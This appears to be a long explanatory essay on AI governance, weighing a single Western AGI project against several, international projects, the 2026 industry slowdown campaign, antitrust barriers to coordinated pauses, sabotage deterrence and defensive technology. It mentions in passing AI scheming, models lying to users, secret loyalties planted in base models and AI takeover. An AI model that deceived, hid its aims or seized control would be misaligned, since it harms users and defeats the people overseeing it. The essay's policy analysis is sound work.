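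Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson examined this choice in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024, revised March 2025), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. They call development centralised when only one project does pre-training, the first stage of training, in which a model learns general abilities from huge amounts of data. A government could centralise development by merging all the projects or by closing all but the leader. By "Western" they mostly mean American, since they assume that AGI will come too soon for any country besides the United States and China to build it.

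### The case for a single project

In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that the leading American developers would merge more or less voluntarily once AGI was clearly close, and that Congress would spend trillions on chips and power. He argued that a start-up isn't equipped to run the country's most important defence project or to withstand the spying it would attract. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) claims that the Chinese Communist Party has almost certainly already penetrated all the leading American developers.

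Some people want nationalisation because they fear concentrated power. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that should not be left in the hands of oligarchs. Nationalising the companies would take that power from their owners but give it to whoever runs the government.

Supporters expect a single project to have several safety benefits. It would have no domestic competitor to beat, so it could finish its tests. It would have all the country's AI computers, which might give it a longer lead over China, and the intelligence agencies could help it guard its secrets. It should also be easier to pause, because fewer people would have to agree. One commenter in the online discussion of *Should there be just one western AGI project?* added that if the project's researchers saw early signs of scheming, where an AI hides its real aims,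 they could study the problem before continuing.

Another commenter there argued that every additional developer might build a misaligned system, even without racing. The commenter compared building an AGI to drawing a ball from an urn, and thought one bad draw could be fatal even if somebody else had drawn an aligned system three months earlier, because attack is easier than defence. A single project could inspect each system it built and use the aligned ones for alignment research before building another.

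One of the essay's authors replied that a single good project might make the others safer. It could find an alignment method and share it, or prove by experiment that ordinary training produces scheming, which would make every developer more careful. The commenter put the chance of meaningfully changing the risk at 75 per cent if the first happened and 30 per cent if the second did, but doubted that companies would share valuable secrets with competitors.

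The author compared five projects, two of which have solved alignment, with one project that has a 40 per cent chance of solving it and so of avoiding catastrophe. The five projects lead to catastrophe if one misaligned system is enough to cause it, but they are safe if one aligned system can protect everybody. Which option is safer therefore depends on whether aligned systems can stop misaligned ones. The author thinks they can for the next few years, but that this could easily reverse once AI can design weapons that could end the world. On that view, the safety case for merging grows as AI becomes more powerful, but so does the danger from whoever controls the merged project.

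### Racing at home and with China

Hadshar and Davidson expect a merger to reduce racing between American companies, though perhaps not by much. Teams inside the merged project could still compete with one another, and a government could restrain separate companies by regulation instead. Companies also have some reason to compete on safety, for example by looking for faults in each other's systems. (In the economic model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, consolidation makes AGI safer only in some circumstances.)

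The effect on racing with China is harder to predict. A country with a longer lead has less reason to hurry, so speeding up now can give it time to slow down later. But merging projects lengthens the US lead only if the United States gains more time from it than China does. Suppose the United States would reach AGI in 36 months and China in 45. The United States could pause for six months and still be first. If pooling computers lets it finish in month 30 and China's pace doesn't change, the lead grows from nine months to 15, enough for a year-long pause. But if China responds by merging its own projects and finishes in month 35, the lead shrinks to five months, and a six-month pause would put the United States second.

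China might speed up even if a merger didn't make American AI any more capable. According to one reply in the discussion, a government that puts all its resources into AGI signals to China that AGI matters more than anything else and that the United States is out to dominate. China might then race harder, try harder to steal the model, or try to slow the Americans down, for instance by blockading Taiwan, which makes the most advanced chips. A merger meant to make AI safe might be less provocative, but according to the same reply, that motive is much less likely than a wish to beat China.

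A longer lead also doesn't guarantee a pause. Hadshar and Davidson point out that a government that justified the merger as necessary to beat China may find it politically harder to slow down at the crucial time. The officials Qian spoke to in Washington couldn't say how long a lead would be enough, which gives some reason to share this worry.

A merger might not even speed up American development. One commenter blamed centralisation for slow progress in fusion energy, where supporters of one large type of reactor won most of the government funding for decades and other designs went largely unexplored. Another replied that fusion had needed better materials and electronics, so centralisation was probably a result of the difficulty and not its cause. People who think alignment needs more time might welcome slower progress. One author considered that position reasonable, but didn't favour bureaucracy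 that also makes a project less competent.

### Concentrated power and security

A merger would concentrate power by removing rivals that could expose misconduct or sell similar AI to the project's opponents. It would also bring the project closer to the government. As Hadshar and Davidson note, there is only one president, who can supervise one project much more closely than six. The project would gain access to the state's resources, and the project and the government would be less able to check each other.

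A single project might still sell its AI widely. One commenter thought it would want to, because it could charge monopoly prices. But it could charge those prices for weaker models and keep its best ones for its own research and planning. One of the authors made roughly this reply.

Hadshar and Davidson mention one way a merger could spread power. If separate American companies would get far enough ahead for the United States to dominate the world, a slow and bureaucratic merged project might leave China strong enough to prevent this. They give the possibility little weight because so many things would have to happen together.

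According to the essay, a single project would probably be harder to steal from, all else being equal, because thieves would have fewer systems to attack and the project would have more to spend on defence. But a merger might provoke more serious attacks sooner, before the defences were ready. The merged project might also employ more people than the separate ones combined, and any of them could be a spy. For example, three companies with 100 employees each might become a national project with 1,000.

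Some commenters thought the essay underrated the problem of the weakest link. One supposed that spies have a 50 per cent chance of stealing from a single project, but a 33 per cent chance at each of three projects because they divide their efforts. If the attempts are independent, the spies then have a 70 per cent chance of at least one success. To bring that down to 50 per cent, each project would have to cut its own risk to about 21 per cent. One reply was that several projects only need to be secure enough, not as secure as a single project, and that the government could probably bring two to five projects up to level 4, perhaps even level 5, on the five-level security scale. That would be a big improvement, but the government would have to want to do it.

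Better security from a merger would probably do more to protect models from criminals than from China. Criminals may give up when theft becomes too difficult, but China has some of the most capable spies and would have an even stronger motive to steal the models after a merger.

### A tentative no

Hadshar and Davidson conclude that centralisation is probably harmful on balance because it concentrates power, but they stress that they are very uncertain and that nobody should be confident it would be good. They would change their minds if it turned out that:

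- a government could make one project secure enough, but not several;
- regulation couldn't restrain racing between American companies;
- China would speed up less than the United States, perhaps for lack of chips;
- somebody had designed a single project that would reliably share its AI and could not easily be used for a coup;
- AI takeover or the spread of world-ending technology was a much greater danger than concentrated power;
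- a very good version of a single project was achievable, or the achievable versions of several projects were bad;
- centralisation was more or less inevitable.

The condition about regulation looks closer to being met than it did in 2024. According to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*, the accord that AI companies signed with President Trump in September 2026 is voluntary, and he has rejected calls to slow development. But the same government that won't regulate several companies would run the single project. Hadshar and Davidson similarly say that good versions of both arrangements depend on a competent government. One commenter gave up writing a post about an Apollo programme for AGI because it seemed obvious that Trump would appoint somebody who didn't care about the dangers.

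They doubt that centralisation is inevitable. Rising costs favour fewer projects, but not necessarily one, and a government can get closer to companies without merging them, for instance by buying shares. CoinGape reports that Trump told TIME he "might" take stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, as the government did in Intel. The Intel deal gave the government about 9.9 per cent of the shares but no board seat.

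The estimate behind the fifth condition matters most. Hadshar and Davidson put the chance of a catastrophe from misalignment below 10 per cent, which they admit is lower than many people's estimates, and they hadn't modelled how the risks compare. A commenter on the essay objected that their argument depends entirely on this low figure. The commenter argued that if AI takes over, it makes no difference which humans controlled the project, and would prefer almost any group of humans in charge to humanity losing control.

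The authors replied that even with a much higher estimate of misalignment risk, the benefit of centralising would be unclear, because it might intensify the race with China. They also think that some human dictatorships could be worse than extinction. The first point is stronger. If merging cuts misalignment risk by a quarter, it lowers an 8 per cent risk by 2 percentage points and a 60 per cent risk by 15. But if merging raises the risk by a quarter because China races harder, a higher estimate makes merging look much worse. So with a high estimate, the effect of merging on misalignment matters more, but it could still be good or bad. The objection still succeeds against anyone who agrees that merging would make AI somewhat safer and opposes it only out of fear of a dictator. Under the loss formula, they have to show that reducing concentrated power is worth the added misalignment risk.

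There are also options between one project and many. One participant in the discussion who defended having several projects became more worried about racing after several companies' models lied to their users and the companies kept their customers anyway. The participant concluded that two projects were probably better than either one or six.

### Designs that share control

A merged project could have limits written into its founding rules. Hadshar and Davidson suggest restricting its right to make money, lobby politicians or invest in media companies. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) recommends specialised internal auditors, a team that measures risks separately from the people who manage them, and a plan for responding to an attempted power grab from within. These measures would help against carelessness or a plot by junior staff, but much less if the head of the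 project were plotting and could dismiss the auditors.

Hadshar and Davidson haven't seen a convincing explanation of what would concretely stop a centralised project from ignoring such checks once it had enormous power. A single project would share its AI only because a policy required it to, and a policy is easier to reverse than competitive pressure.

One design limits the central project to pre-training. A single body trains the base models and tests them for catastrophic dangers, then more than five private companies adapt the models, build products and compete to sell them. Only the central body may exceed a set limit on computing power for pre-training, so the companies can't race at that stage. Because the body can't sell anything, it can't charge monopoly prices or earn profits to spend on politics.

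The weakness is that the body would always have the newest model first. It would be allowed to adapt models into AI researchers for its own work, and the people running it could misuse them. It could also plant a secret loyalty in the base model, which every company's product might inherit. The companies would have trouble resisting, since the body could refuse them the next model and they might no longer have the staff or computers to train their own. Outside inspectors with access to the body's data centres could detect a breach, but stopping one would require a court or another part of government able to shut them down. The design also assumes that most capability comes from pre-training. If companies can add a great deal in later stages of training, they may race there instead.

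**Required sales of older weights.** A government could require the leading developer to sell its competitors the weights of any model trained with a tenth as much effective computing power as its best one. "Effective" means that the measure also counts improvements in algorithms. If effective computing power grows by a factor of $g$ each year, competitors can buy a model that is

$$\frac{12}{\log_{10} g}$$

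months behind. That is 12 months if growth is tenfold a year, and six months if it is a hundredfold. So the permitted lead gets shorter as progress speeds up, which is when a lead is most dangerous.

A leader could evade the rule by hiding its best model, which would make the models it had to sell even older, so regulators would have to measure how much computing power it used. If the leader openly stopped selling, its competitors would at least keep the weights they had already bought. With tenfold growth, though, those weights would be a hundredfold behind the leader's best model after a year, unless the buyers had improved them. Each buyer would also be another target for thieves. The rule works best while other companies have enough computers to use the weights, so it suits a market with one strong leader better than a complete monopoly.

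**Cheap access to near-frontier models.** A developer could instead be required to offer everyone cheap access to models almost as good as its best through an API, which lets people send requests to a model running on the developer's computers. The developer then couldn't keep all its advanced AI to itself or charge very high prices, and it could still watch for and block criminals. But it could also secretly give an opposition party worse answers, or cut everyone off within minutes, leaving them with no access unless there was a second supplier.

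Selling weights is therefore the hardest of these measures to reverse, but it raises misuse risk the most. API access protects best against criminals and is the easiest to withdraw. Hadshar and Davidson think that if governments implemented such limits and outside oversight well, a decisive strategic advantage could become very unlikely, though the leading project would still be hugely powerful.

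### An international project

A merger within one country can't end a race between countries. One commenter in the discussion therefore argues that the case for merging American and Chinese projects is probably stronger than the case for merging American ones, since no regulator has authority over both countries. But such a merger is much less likely to happen. And a project that included every major power would have no outside rival, which is the situation Caplan feared.

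Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) considers how a project with a narrower membership could end up ruling the world without setting out to.

1. The first project to build AGI has to decide which rules the system follows, and by default the project's board has the final say.
2. If a large intelligence explosion follows, the project soon has superintelligence, and with it a decisive strategic advantage unless somebody quickly stops it.
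3. The board can then decide what happens to everyone else, including whether to give any power back.

The conclusion depends on how fast the intelligence explosion is, how long it lasts, and whether the project can manage without outsiders. According to the note, a company is least likely to end up in this position because its government could take it over. Other countries might restrain a single government by threatening war or withholding chipmaking equipment. A coalition with several armies and the whole chip supply chain would be harder to restrain. Internationalising a project therefore adds internal checks but weakens those from other countries.

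Forethought thinks the possibility of a world government makes a coalition of democracies more desirable, but doesn't claim that one would be best overall. If one member became authoritarian, the others could oppose it. Forethought would leave out authoritarian countries, partly because the United States is unlikely to accept a global democracy. It also compares how many people each arrangement represents. Going from one ruler to 100 million citizens multiplies the number by 100 million, while extending representation to all 8 billion people multiplies it by only another 80. The comparison assumes that citizens of member states control the project, which is in doubt.

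A more detailed proposal is modelled on Intelsat, which began as an international organisation that owned a global network of communications satellites. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) argues that Intelsat is a better model than the Manhattan Project because AGI will probably have mainly commercial uses. Gibbons's *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (2026) likewise argues that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy.

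Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes a project with nine founding members. These would be the Five Eyes countries plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are essential to making chips. The United States would have 52 per cent of the votes and the other eight would share 15 per cent. Ordinary decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, such as what values to train into the AI or when to release a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders.

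This limit on American power could be weaker than it looks. Other countries and companies could buy up to 23 per cent of the project, but companies wouldn't get votes. If companies bought all of that 23 per cent and only countries' shares counted in votes, the United States would hold 52 of the 77 voting shares, or 68 per cent. The only remaining limit would then be the founders' agreement, which the draft treaty attached to the proposal doesn't mention.

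The proposal includes physical safeguards against a takeover by the strongest member. Half the data centres would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to off switches for the centres. If the technology allows it, the project would encrypt the model's weights and divide them among the founders, so that nobody could decrypt them unless two-thirds of the founders agreed. These safeguards are better than a promise, but a model has to be decrypted before it can run, and American soldiers could seize a running model and disconnect the switch in any centre on American soil. The other members could then shut down their own half of the computers and stop supplying equipment for making chips. That would be a strong threat if progress took years, but it would do little to deter the United States if the model needed only a few months to become superintelligent.

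Both notes propose temporary founding terms, because people will probably design a better system after more thought and with AI to help them. The draft treaty would replace the terms within five years of AGI, or in 2045 if that comes sooner. But whoever controls the AI by then would have most of the bargaining power.

Countries outside the coalition would have the same reasons as China to steal the model, cut corners or attack, and the threat they would see is a world government. Forethought proposes offering countries that stop training frontier models cheap access to AI, a share of the equity and a commitment not to violate their sovereignty. The access and equity would be valuable from the start, but the commitment matters most once the project is strong enough to break it. Outsiders would therefore have reason to demand some power over the project as well as a share of its income.

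The forum post *My rough ranking of different ways superintelligence could be developed* ranks an international coalition as the safest option. But that coalition hopes for a lead of more than ten years, at least eighteen times the current lead of the best American models over the best Chinese ones.

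## Ways to keep several actors while easing the race

A government can ease a race without merging the projects in it. It can slow all of them by the same amount, reduce what a developer loses by finishing second, or make any attempt at dominance likely to fail. Companies can also try to slow down together without waiting for a government. The developers stay separate under all these plans, but some plans give a regulator, a coalition or the leading companies new power over everyone else.

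### The slowdown campaign of 2026

In late July 2026, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that AI companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, that competition kept any company or country from slowing down alone, and that the world lacked the tools to slow everyone down. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. They didn't ask for a stop or a pause, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

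About 10 per cent of Anthropic's staff, 3 per cent of OpenAI's and 2 per cent of Google DeepMind's had signed the letter soon after publication, according to a count passed on by the blogger thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Both companies endorsed the letter, and Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said his company had helped to shape its wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. The request was modest enough that people could support it without thinking AI was already moving too fast. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute complained that it made the danger sound manageable, since he thinks security measures would be futile against AI that can improve itself.

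In September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for an actual slowdown and proposed three steps.

1. Every leading company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. They check whether it keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains its models.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to "unchecked AI progress".
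3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify them.

Amodei immediately committed Anthropic to the first step. He thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn from them how a dangerous system might behave. Today's models can deceive people and break into computers, so researchers can study dangerous behavior directly, and he believes another year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the danger.

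Altman agreed with the call for pacing and promised to admit outside evaluators too. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote "Dario is right", though Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that this does not endorse any specific policy. According to Parekh (2026), in *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’*, the heads of Google DeepMind and Microsoft also supported Amodei, while Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia had dissented two days earlier. Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*, reports that President Trump opposed a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins". Kumari adds that Altman named loss of control over AI and too much power in the hands of one person or company as the two main risks.

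Musk later said that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could keep new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding capabilities would reduce misuse risk for a while, because criminals would get them later. But unlike slowing research, it would let companies develop more dangerous systems just as quickly. It would also concentrate power more than any other way of slowing down, because it would widen the gap between what a chief executive and everybody else can use, and followers would learn less from the leader's products.

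The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and the leaders of six companies signed on 29 September, covers scrutiny rather than speed. According to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, each company promises to:

- monitor its models for dangerous capabilities and misalignment;
- have an internal team check that the monitoring works;
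- bring in an independent external auditor or evaluator;
- put an independent committee of its board in charge of all this.

None of these four layers limits how fast a company may improve its models. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that there is no common auditor or single testing method. According to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but did not sign, and no Chinese developer took part.

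In November, Amodei outlined a law that would add speed limits to prevent AI systems from improving themselves without human involvement (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026). He also reported that outside evaluators had started work at Anthropic. But thezvi says in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies are giving evaluators less access than they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property. If a rival doubts that the evaluators can see everything, their reports give it less reason to slow down.

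Besides helping with pacing, full access would let an evaluator examine training data and internal use of the models, which could reveal a secret loyalty in a model or a chief executive's private exemption from the rules. This first step would therefore be valuable even if the other two failed.

### Why an agreement to pause may be illegal

Amodei says that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging". Felstead (2026) explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that the difficulty comes from US antitrust law.

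1. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. A company that pauses by its own choice has made no agreement, so the law hardly concerns it.
2. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits for competition against the harm. They condemn a few kinds outright, without considering the reasons for them.
3. Agreements to limit output are a standard example of the second group.
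4. Companies that agree to pause promise their competitors to hold back new products for a while. A court could treat that promise as a limit on output, in which case the pause is illegal however good its purpose.
5. A court that did apply the rule of reason might still not accept safety as a benefit. An engineers' association once defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition endangered the public. The Supreme Court rejected this as an attack on the basic policy of the Act.

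The legal risk depends on how the companies arrange the pause. Felstead discusses a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer stops work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and other developers then stop work on similar models until somebody has dealt with the danger. If every company decides for itself whether to stop, there is little legal risk, but no company can count on the others to stop. A formal contract to stop is the most reliable version but carries the most legal risk. As an intermediate option, each company could sign a separate contract with the same auditor, who runs the tests and triggers the pauses. Felstead considers this easier to defend, though one company's failed test would still hold back another's product.

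A written commitment, notices to competitors, inspections and penalties make a pause trustworthy, but they would also help a plaintiff prove that an agreement exists and what its terms are.

AI might be different enough from engineering for a court to be lenient, because the harm could be catastrophic and would mostly fall on people who never bought the product. But a company's lawyers have to consider the years of litigation before any such ruling. Plaintiffs can claim three times their losses, and state attorneys general can sue even if the federal government has decided not to. A favorable letter from the US Justice Department would therefore give only partial protection.

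Felstead suggests that the federal agencies publish guidance on when they would judge a pause under the rule of reason. A law requiring developers to stop when a model crosses a specified threshold is the cleaner solution, since developers who obey it aren't conspiring, but he thinks Congress is unlikely to pass one soon.

He doesn't want a general exemption, and *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls even the request for one "a ruse". The suspicion is reasonable, because the rule that blocks a safety pause also stops the leading companies from dividing up the market or agreeing to deny a newcomer computers. Companies that meet to discuss when to release models could easily discuss prices as well. An exemption would be safer if it covered only pauses triggered by published tests, expired after a fixed period, and let a government observer attend every meeting.

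### The charge that safety rules protect incumbents

The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that pacing would greatly benefit Anthropic and other established companies, which can afford evaluators, lawyers and long tests that a start-up may not survive. The article also expresses doubt that the evaluators would be independent, and says that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years for this work. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but notes that Anthropic is currently winning and preparing to go public. Karpf asks why the industry should be allowed to police itself.

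The cost argument is strong against rules that apply to everyone. If the required tests cost $100 million a year, that is 0.2 per cent of the budget of a company that spends $50 billion, but half the budget of one that spends $200 million. The usual reply is to regulate only the largest projects. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed mandatory testing only for models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. A newcomer that reaches such a threshold is already spending heavily, so the tests would add relatively little to its costs.

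A threshold needs regular revision, though. As algorithms improve, a small company may be able to build a dangerous model without reaching it. If regulators respond by lowering the threshold, they bring in the small companies it was meant to spare. Regulators can order a company to withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but they can't recall downloaded copies of an open-weight model. Rules against misuse would therefore weigh more heavily on open-weight developers. Some of that burden is justified, but it also weakens a check on the companies with closed models.

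Slower development could even help smaller competitors by making it cheaper to keep up. In the earlier example, the industry had room for six companies when staying at the frontier cost each $50 billion a year. If a slowdown reduced that cost to $30 billion, there would be room for ten. This works only if companies spend less during the slowdown, and they might instead keep buying computers to be ready when it ends.

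Pacing could benefit the public even though Anthropic has a commercial interest in it. But that interest is a good reason not to let Anthropic and its competitors write the rules or choose their own inspectors. Amodei partly accepts this, saying in the November essay, as quoted by thezvi, that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies "as a complete solution".

### Who is ahead when the slowdown ends

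A slowdown can preserve or remove the leader's advantage, depending on the rule. If capability doubles every year and the second company is six months behind, the leader is 1.4 times as capable.

If the leader and the follower both stop for a year, the gap between them stays the same. If both work at half speed, the leader stays 1.4 times as capable, but the follower needs a year instead of six months to reach the leader's present level. If the rule instead forbids anyone to go beyond the leader's present level, the follower catches up after six months.

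Amodei writes that coordinated pacing would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Such a rule would keep the companies in their present order, which makes it less attractive to those behind. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, thinks that Anthropic and OpenAI already dominate the frontier and that others will struggle to catch up. Freezing the current leads would help preserve the two companies' dominance.

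Freezing a lead is still much better than letting it grow in an intelligence explosion. In the earlier example of accelerating progress, a three-month lead made the leader 1.2 times as capable as the follower at the start and 4.8 times as capable at the peak. A speed limit that stopped the acceleration would have kept the ratio at 1.2.

A ceiling on capability spreads power more widely, but it also brings all the companies to the same level. If the ceiling then disappears suddenly, they face the closest possible race, and the basic race model predicts the least safety when the race is closest. A regulator could avoid this by raising the ceiling gradually as safety research advances. Companies could still compete on price and reliability below the ceiling, but they would gain nothing from being the first to pass it.

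Cheating would undo much of the benefit of a slowdown. A company that secretly worked at full speed for a year while its competitors worked at half speed would gain six months on them. Without good inspections, the least honest developer could take the lead.

Whoever enforces the slowdown gains power over all the developers. The US government already uses some of this power. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and divide it into restricted tiers after officials judged its capabilities too dangerous. Officials could also delay a release to punish a company that disobeys them. Amodei would allow the government to block a model only over the risk of cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, or automated research that worsens these. He also wants safeguards against political favouritism. Published thresholds and quick court appeals would help,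 but courts often defer to the government when it claims that national security is at stake.

In *d/acc: one year later*, an essay from January 2025, the Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin suggested a technical limit on the power of whoever enforces a slowdown. Large AI computers would contain a chip that needs new digital signatures every week from three international bodies. If the bodies stopped signing, the world's AI computing power could fall by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two. No signature could authorise one computer without authorising all the others, so the bodies could slow AI but couldn't choose who leads by sparing a favoured company or shutting down a disobedient one. Buterin regards this as a last resort if making companies liable for harm isn't enough. It would be hard to set up because every major chipmaker would have to take part.

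### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Rules for American companies don't bind China. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes how several powers might restrain one another without trust, an arrangement it calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote the paper with Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI.

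1. If a state makes a bid for AI dominance, its rivals are in danger whether it succeeds or loses control of the AI.
2. AI projects are easy to damage. A rival could secretly spoil a training run, attack a data centre's power supply through computer networks or, as a last resort, bomb it.
3. A state that expects such an attack gains little by making the bid, so it holds back.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the major powers are already roughly in this position. They want governments to make it more stable by saying in advance which actions would provoke which responses, by building data centres far from cities, and by allowing some inspection. They combine deterrence with controls to keep AI chips and dangerous models away from terrorists.

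The plan leaves several powers standing, and it reduces the reward for racing rather than the number of racers. A simple calculation shows what it requires. Let $V$ be what a state gains if its bid succeeds, $K$ what it loses if rivals wreck the project, and $q$ the probability that they do. The threat deters the state if

$$q > \frac{V}{V + K}.$$

If $V$ is 100 and the sabotage does 25 in damage to the state, rivals have to succeed more than 80 per cent of the time to deter it. If the damage is 100, the threshold falls to 50 per cent. Less reliable sabotage therefore has to be more severe to deter, and more severe sabotage makes war more likely.

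It is doubtful that this would work reliably, because rivals have to notice the bid. Satellites can detect a huge data centre, but not a better algorithm running in an existing one. Sabotage may also cause only a short delay if the project keeps copies of its model elsewhere. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq continued its nuclear work in secret, and some historians think the attack made it more determined.

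It is also unclear when a rival should strike. Nuclear deterrence responds to an unmistakable event, whereas AI improves gradually and the same systems run factories and hospitals. An early attack would look like unprovoked aggression against a country's economy, and a late one might fail. Two governments could honestly disagree about whether anyone has crossed the threshold for an attack. Katzke and Futerman count such pre-emptive attacks among the disasters a race could cause. Placing data centres in deserts reduces the deaths an attack would cause but not the chance that a nuclear power retaliates.

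The threat of attack could strengthen or weaken safety efforts. A government that fears attack if its AI looks out of control has a reason to be careful and to show that it is, but also to hide its data centres and admit fewer outsiders, which would hinder evaluators. The threat doesn't slow companies that compete below the threshold for an attack, and it protects citizens from a foreign government but not from their own.

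### A leading coalition of democracies

Amodei would rather see democracies hold a large lead over their adversaries than a balance of power between them. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he proposes a coalition of democracies that would share AI chips and the equipment for making them, and deny both to adversaries. Members would coordinate safety rules, defend one another, and spread the economic benefits. They would keep their own governments, but would have to reject AI-powered repression and accept safeguards at home, such as a ban on using fully autonomous weapons against their own people. Other countries could join once they met the standards, and ideally the whole world eventually would.

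The proposal develops an idea from Dario Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. That October the physicist Max Tegmark, who heads the Future of Life Institute, replied in *The Hopium Wars: the AGI Entente Delusion*. Tegmark argued that researchers were closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it, so the first country to build it would probably lose control of it, with disastrous results for itself and everyone else. In his view, this race differs from an arms race because even the winner wouldn't benefit. He proposed that the United States and China each impose binding safety standards on their own companies. They wouldn't need to trust each other at first, he argued, because neither government wants one of its companies to build something that could overthrow it. Both could then press other countries to adopt similar standards. In the meantime, people would get most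 of AI's benefits from "tool AI", systems that do particular jobs under human control.

The two disagree mainly about what a lead can achieve. If control is achievable with another year or two of work, a coalition that is far enough ahead has time to do it, but if it would take decades, a lead only determines who loses control first. Tegmark's argument from self-interest also has a gap, since governments must believe in the danger before they will act on it, and Trump has said that winning matters most.

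Amodei has since moved some way towards Tegmark. He now wants to slow the frontier and seek an agreement with China, but without giving up the lead over China. That is difficult because the lead is six and a half months, according to 80,000 Hours, which is shorter than the year or two he hopes to gain. He would keep China behind by tightening chip controls and preventing it from stealing or distilling American models, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Because Chinese developers depend on American chips and learn from American models, their progress might slow along with the frontier, though it is uncertain by how much.

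China may also refuse to cooperate with a plan that keeps it behind. Alberto quotes the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, which described Amodei's proposal as an attempt to preserve American hegemony. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks how China would react to an overwhelming American advantage, and how a slightly better model is supposed to lead to military domination when factories, energy and minerals also matter. If China were convinced that the coalition meant to dominate it, hostility would grow and both sides would feel more pressure to cut corners.

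The coalition's rules would limit the power of members' governments at home, which deterrence doesn't do. Its members could also restrain one another, although the United States would have most of the AI. But a three-year lead in AI, which Amodei compares to marines from the Second World War facing medieval swordsmen, would give the coalition a decisive strategic advantage and leave everyone outside dependent on its goodwill. A smaller lead would let China defend itself, but would also allow less time for safety work.

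### Restraint that each side can check

The United States and China could instead both limit the training of their largest models and let each other verify the limits, for example by counting chips and monitoring the electricity use of data centres. Neither would have to merge its projects with the other's or accept a permanent disadvantage. This slows development and, if it works for a while, probably reduces the hostility too. In Katzke and Futerman's version of the game, a state should hold back even if it thinks there is only a 12 per cent chance that its rival will, but in the RAND model it needs solid evidence that the other side hasn't sped up.

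Inspectors can count computers much more easily than they can detect better algorithms, so a limit would probably have to tighten as algorithms improved. The incident channel that the two governments announced in September 2026 is a small beginning, since it only helps them tell each other about accidents. A treaty of this kind would also leave each government's power over its own people unchanged.

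### Defence first, and more than one supplier

Other strategies try to make a lead less useful. Buterin called for this in *My techno-optimism* (2023) under the name "d/acc", in which the "d" stands for defensive, and also for decentralised or democratic. Instead of slowing all technology, people would speed up the kinds that protect without giving anyone control over others. He gave examples in four areas:

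- resilient local supplies of energy and food;
- protection against disease, such as cleaner indoor air and faster vaccines;
- more secure software;
- tools that help people to judge what is true without a central censor.

If the defensive technologies that d/acc promotes work, an attacker needs a bigger lead to overpower anyone. A lead is then less decisive, which makes coming second less frightening and helps protect against criminals, governments and rogue AI. This approach also needs no treaty, because a country that improves its own ventilation or software benefits even if nobody else does. Its main weakness is speed, since companies can release a new model every few months, whereas refitting buildings takes decades. Some defensive work also helps attackers, who can use the same tools to find flaws in software. It is also hard to see which defence would hold against a misaligned superintelligent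 system, so d/acc works better alongside a slowdown than as a replacement for one.

Buterin also asked his Twitter followers whether they would rather delay highly advanced AI by ten years or let one particular group monopolise it. He asked about nine groups, including companies, governments and international bodies, and a majority preferred the delay in every case. His followers are not a random sample, but the result suggests that some people would accept a long slowdown to avoid a monopoly and might well reject a slowdown that created one.

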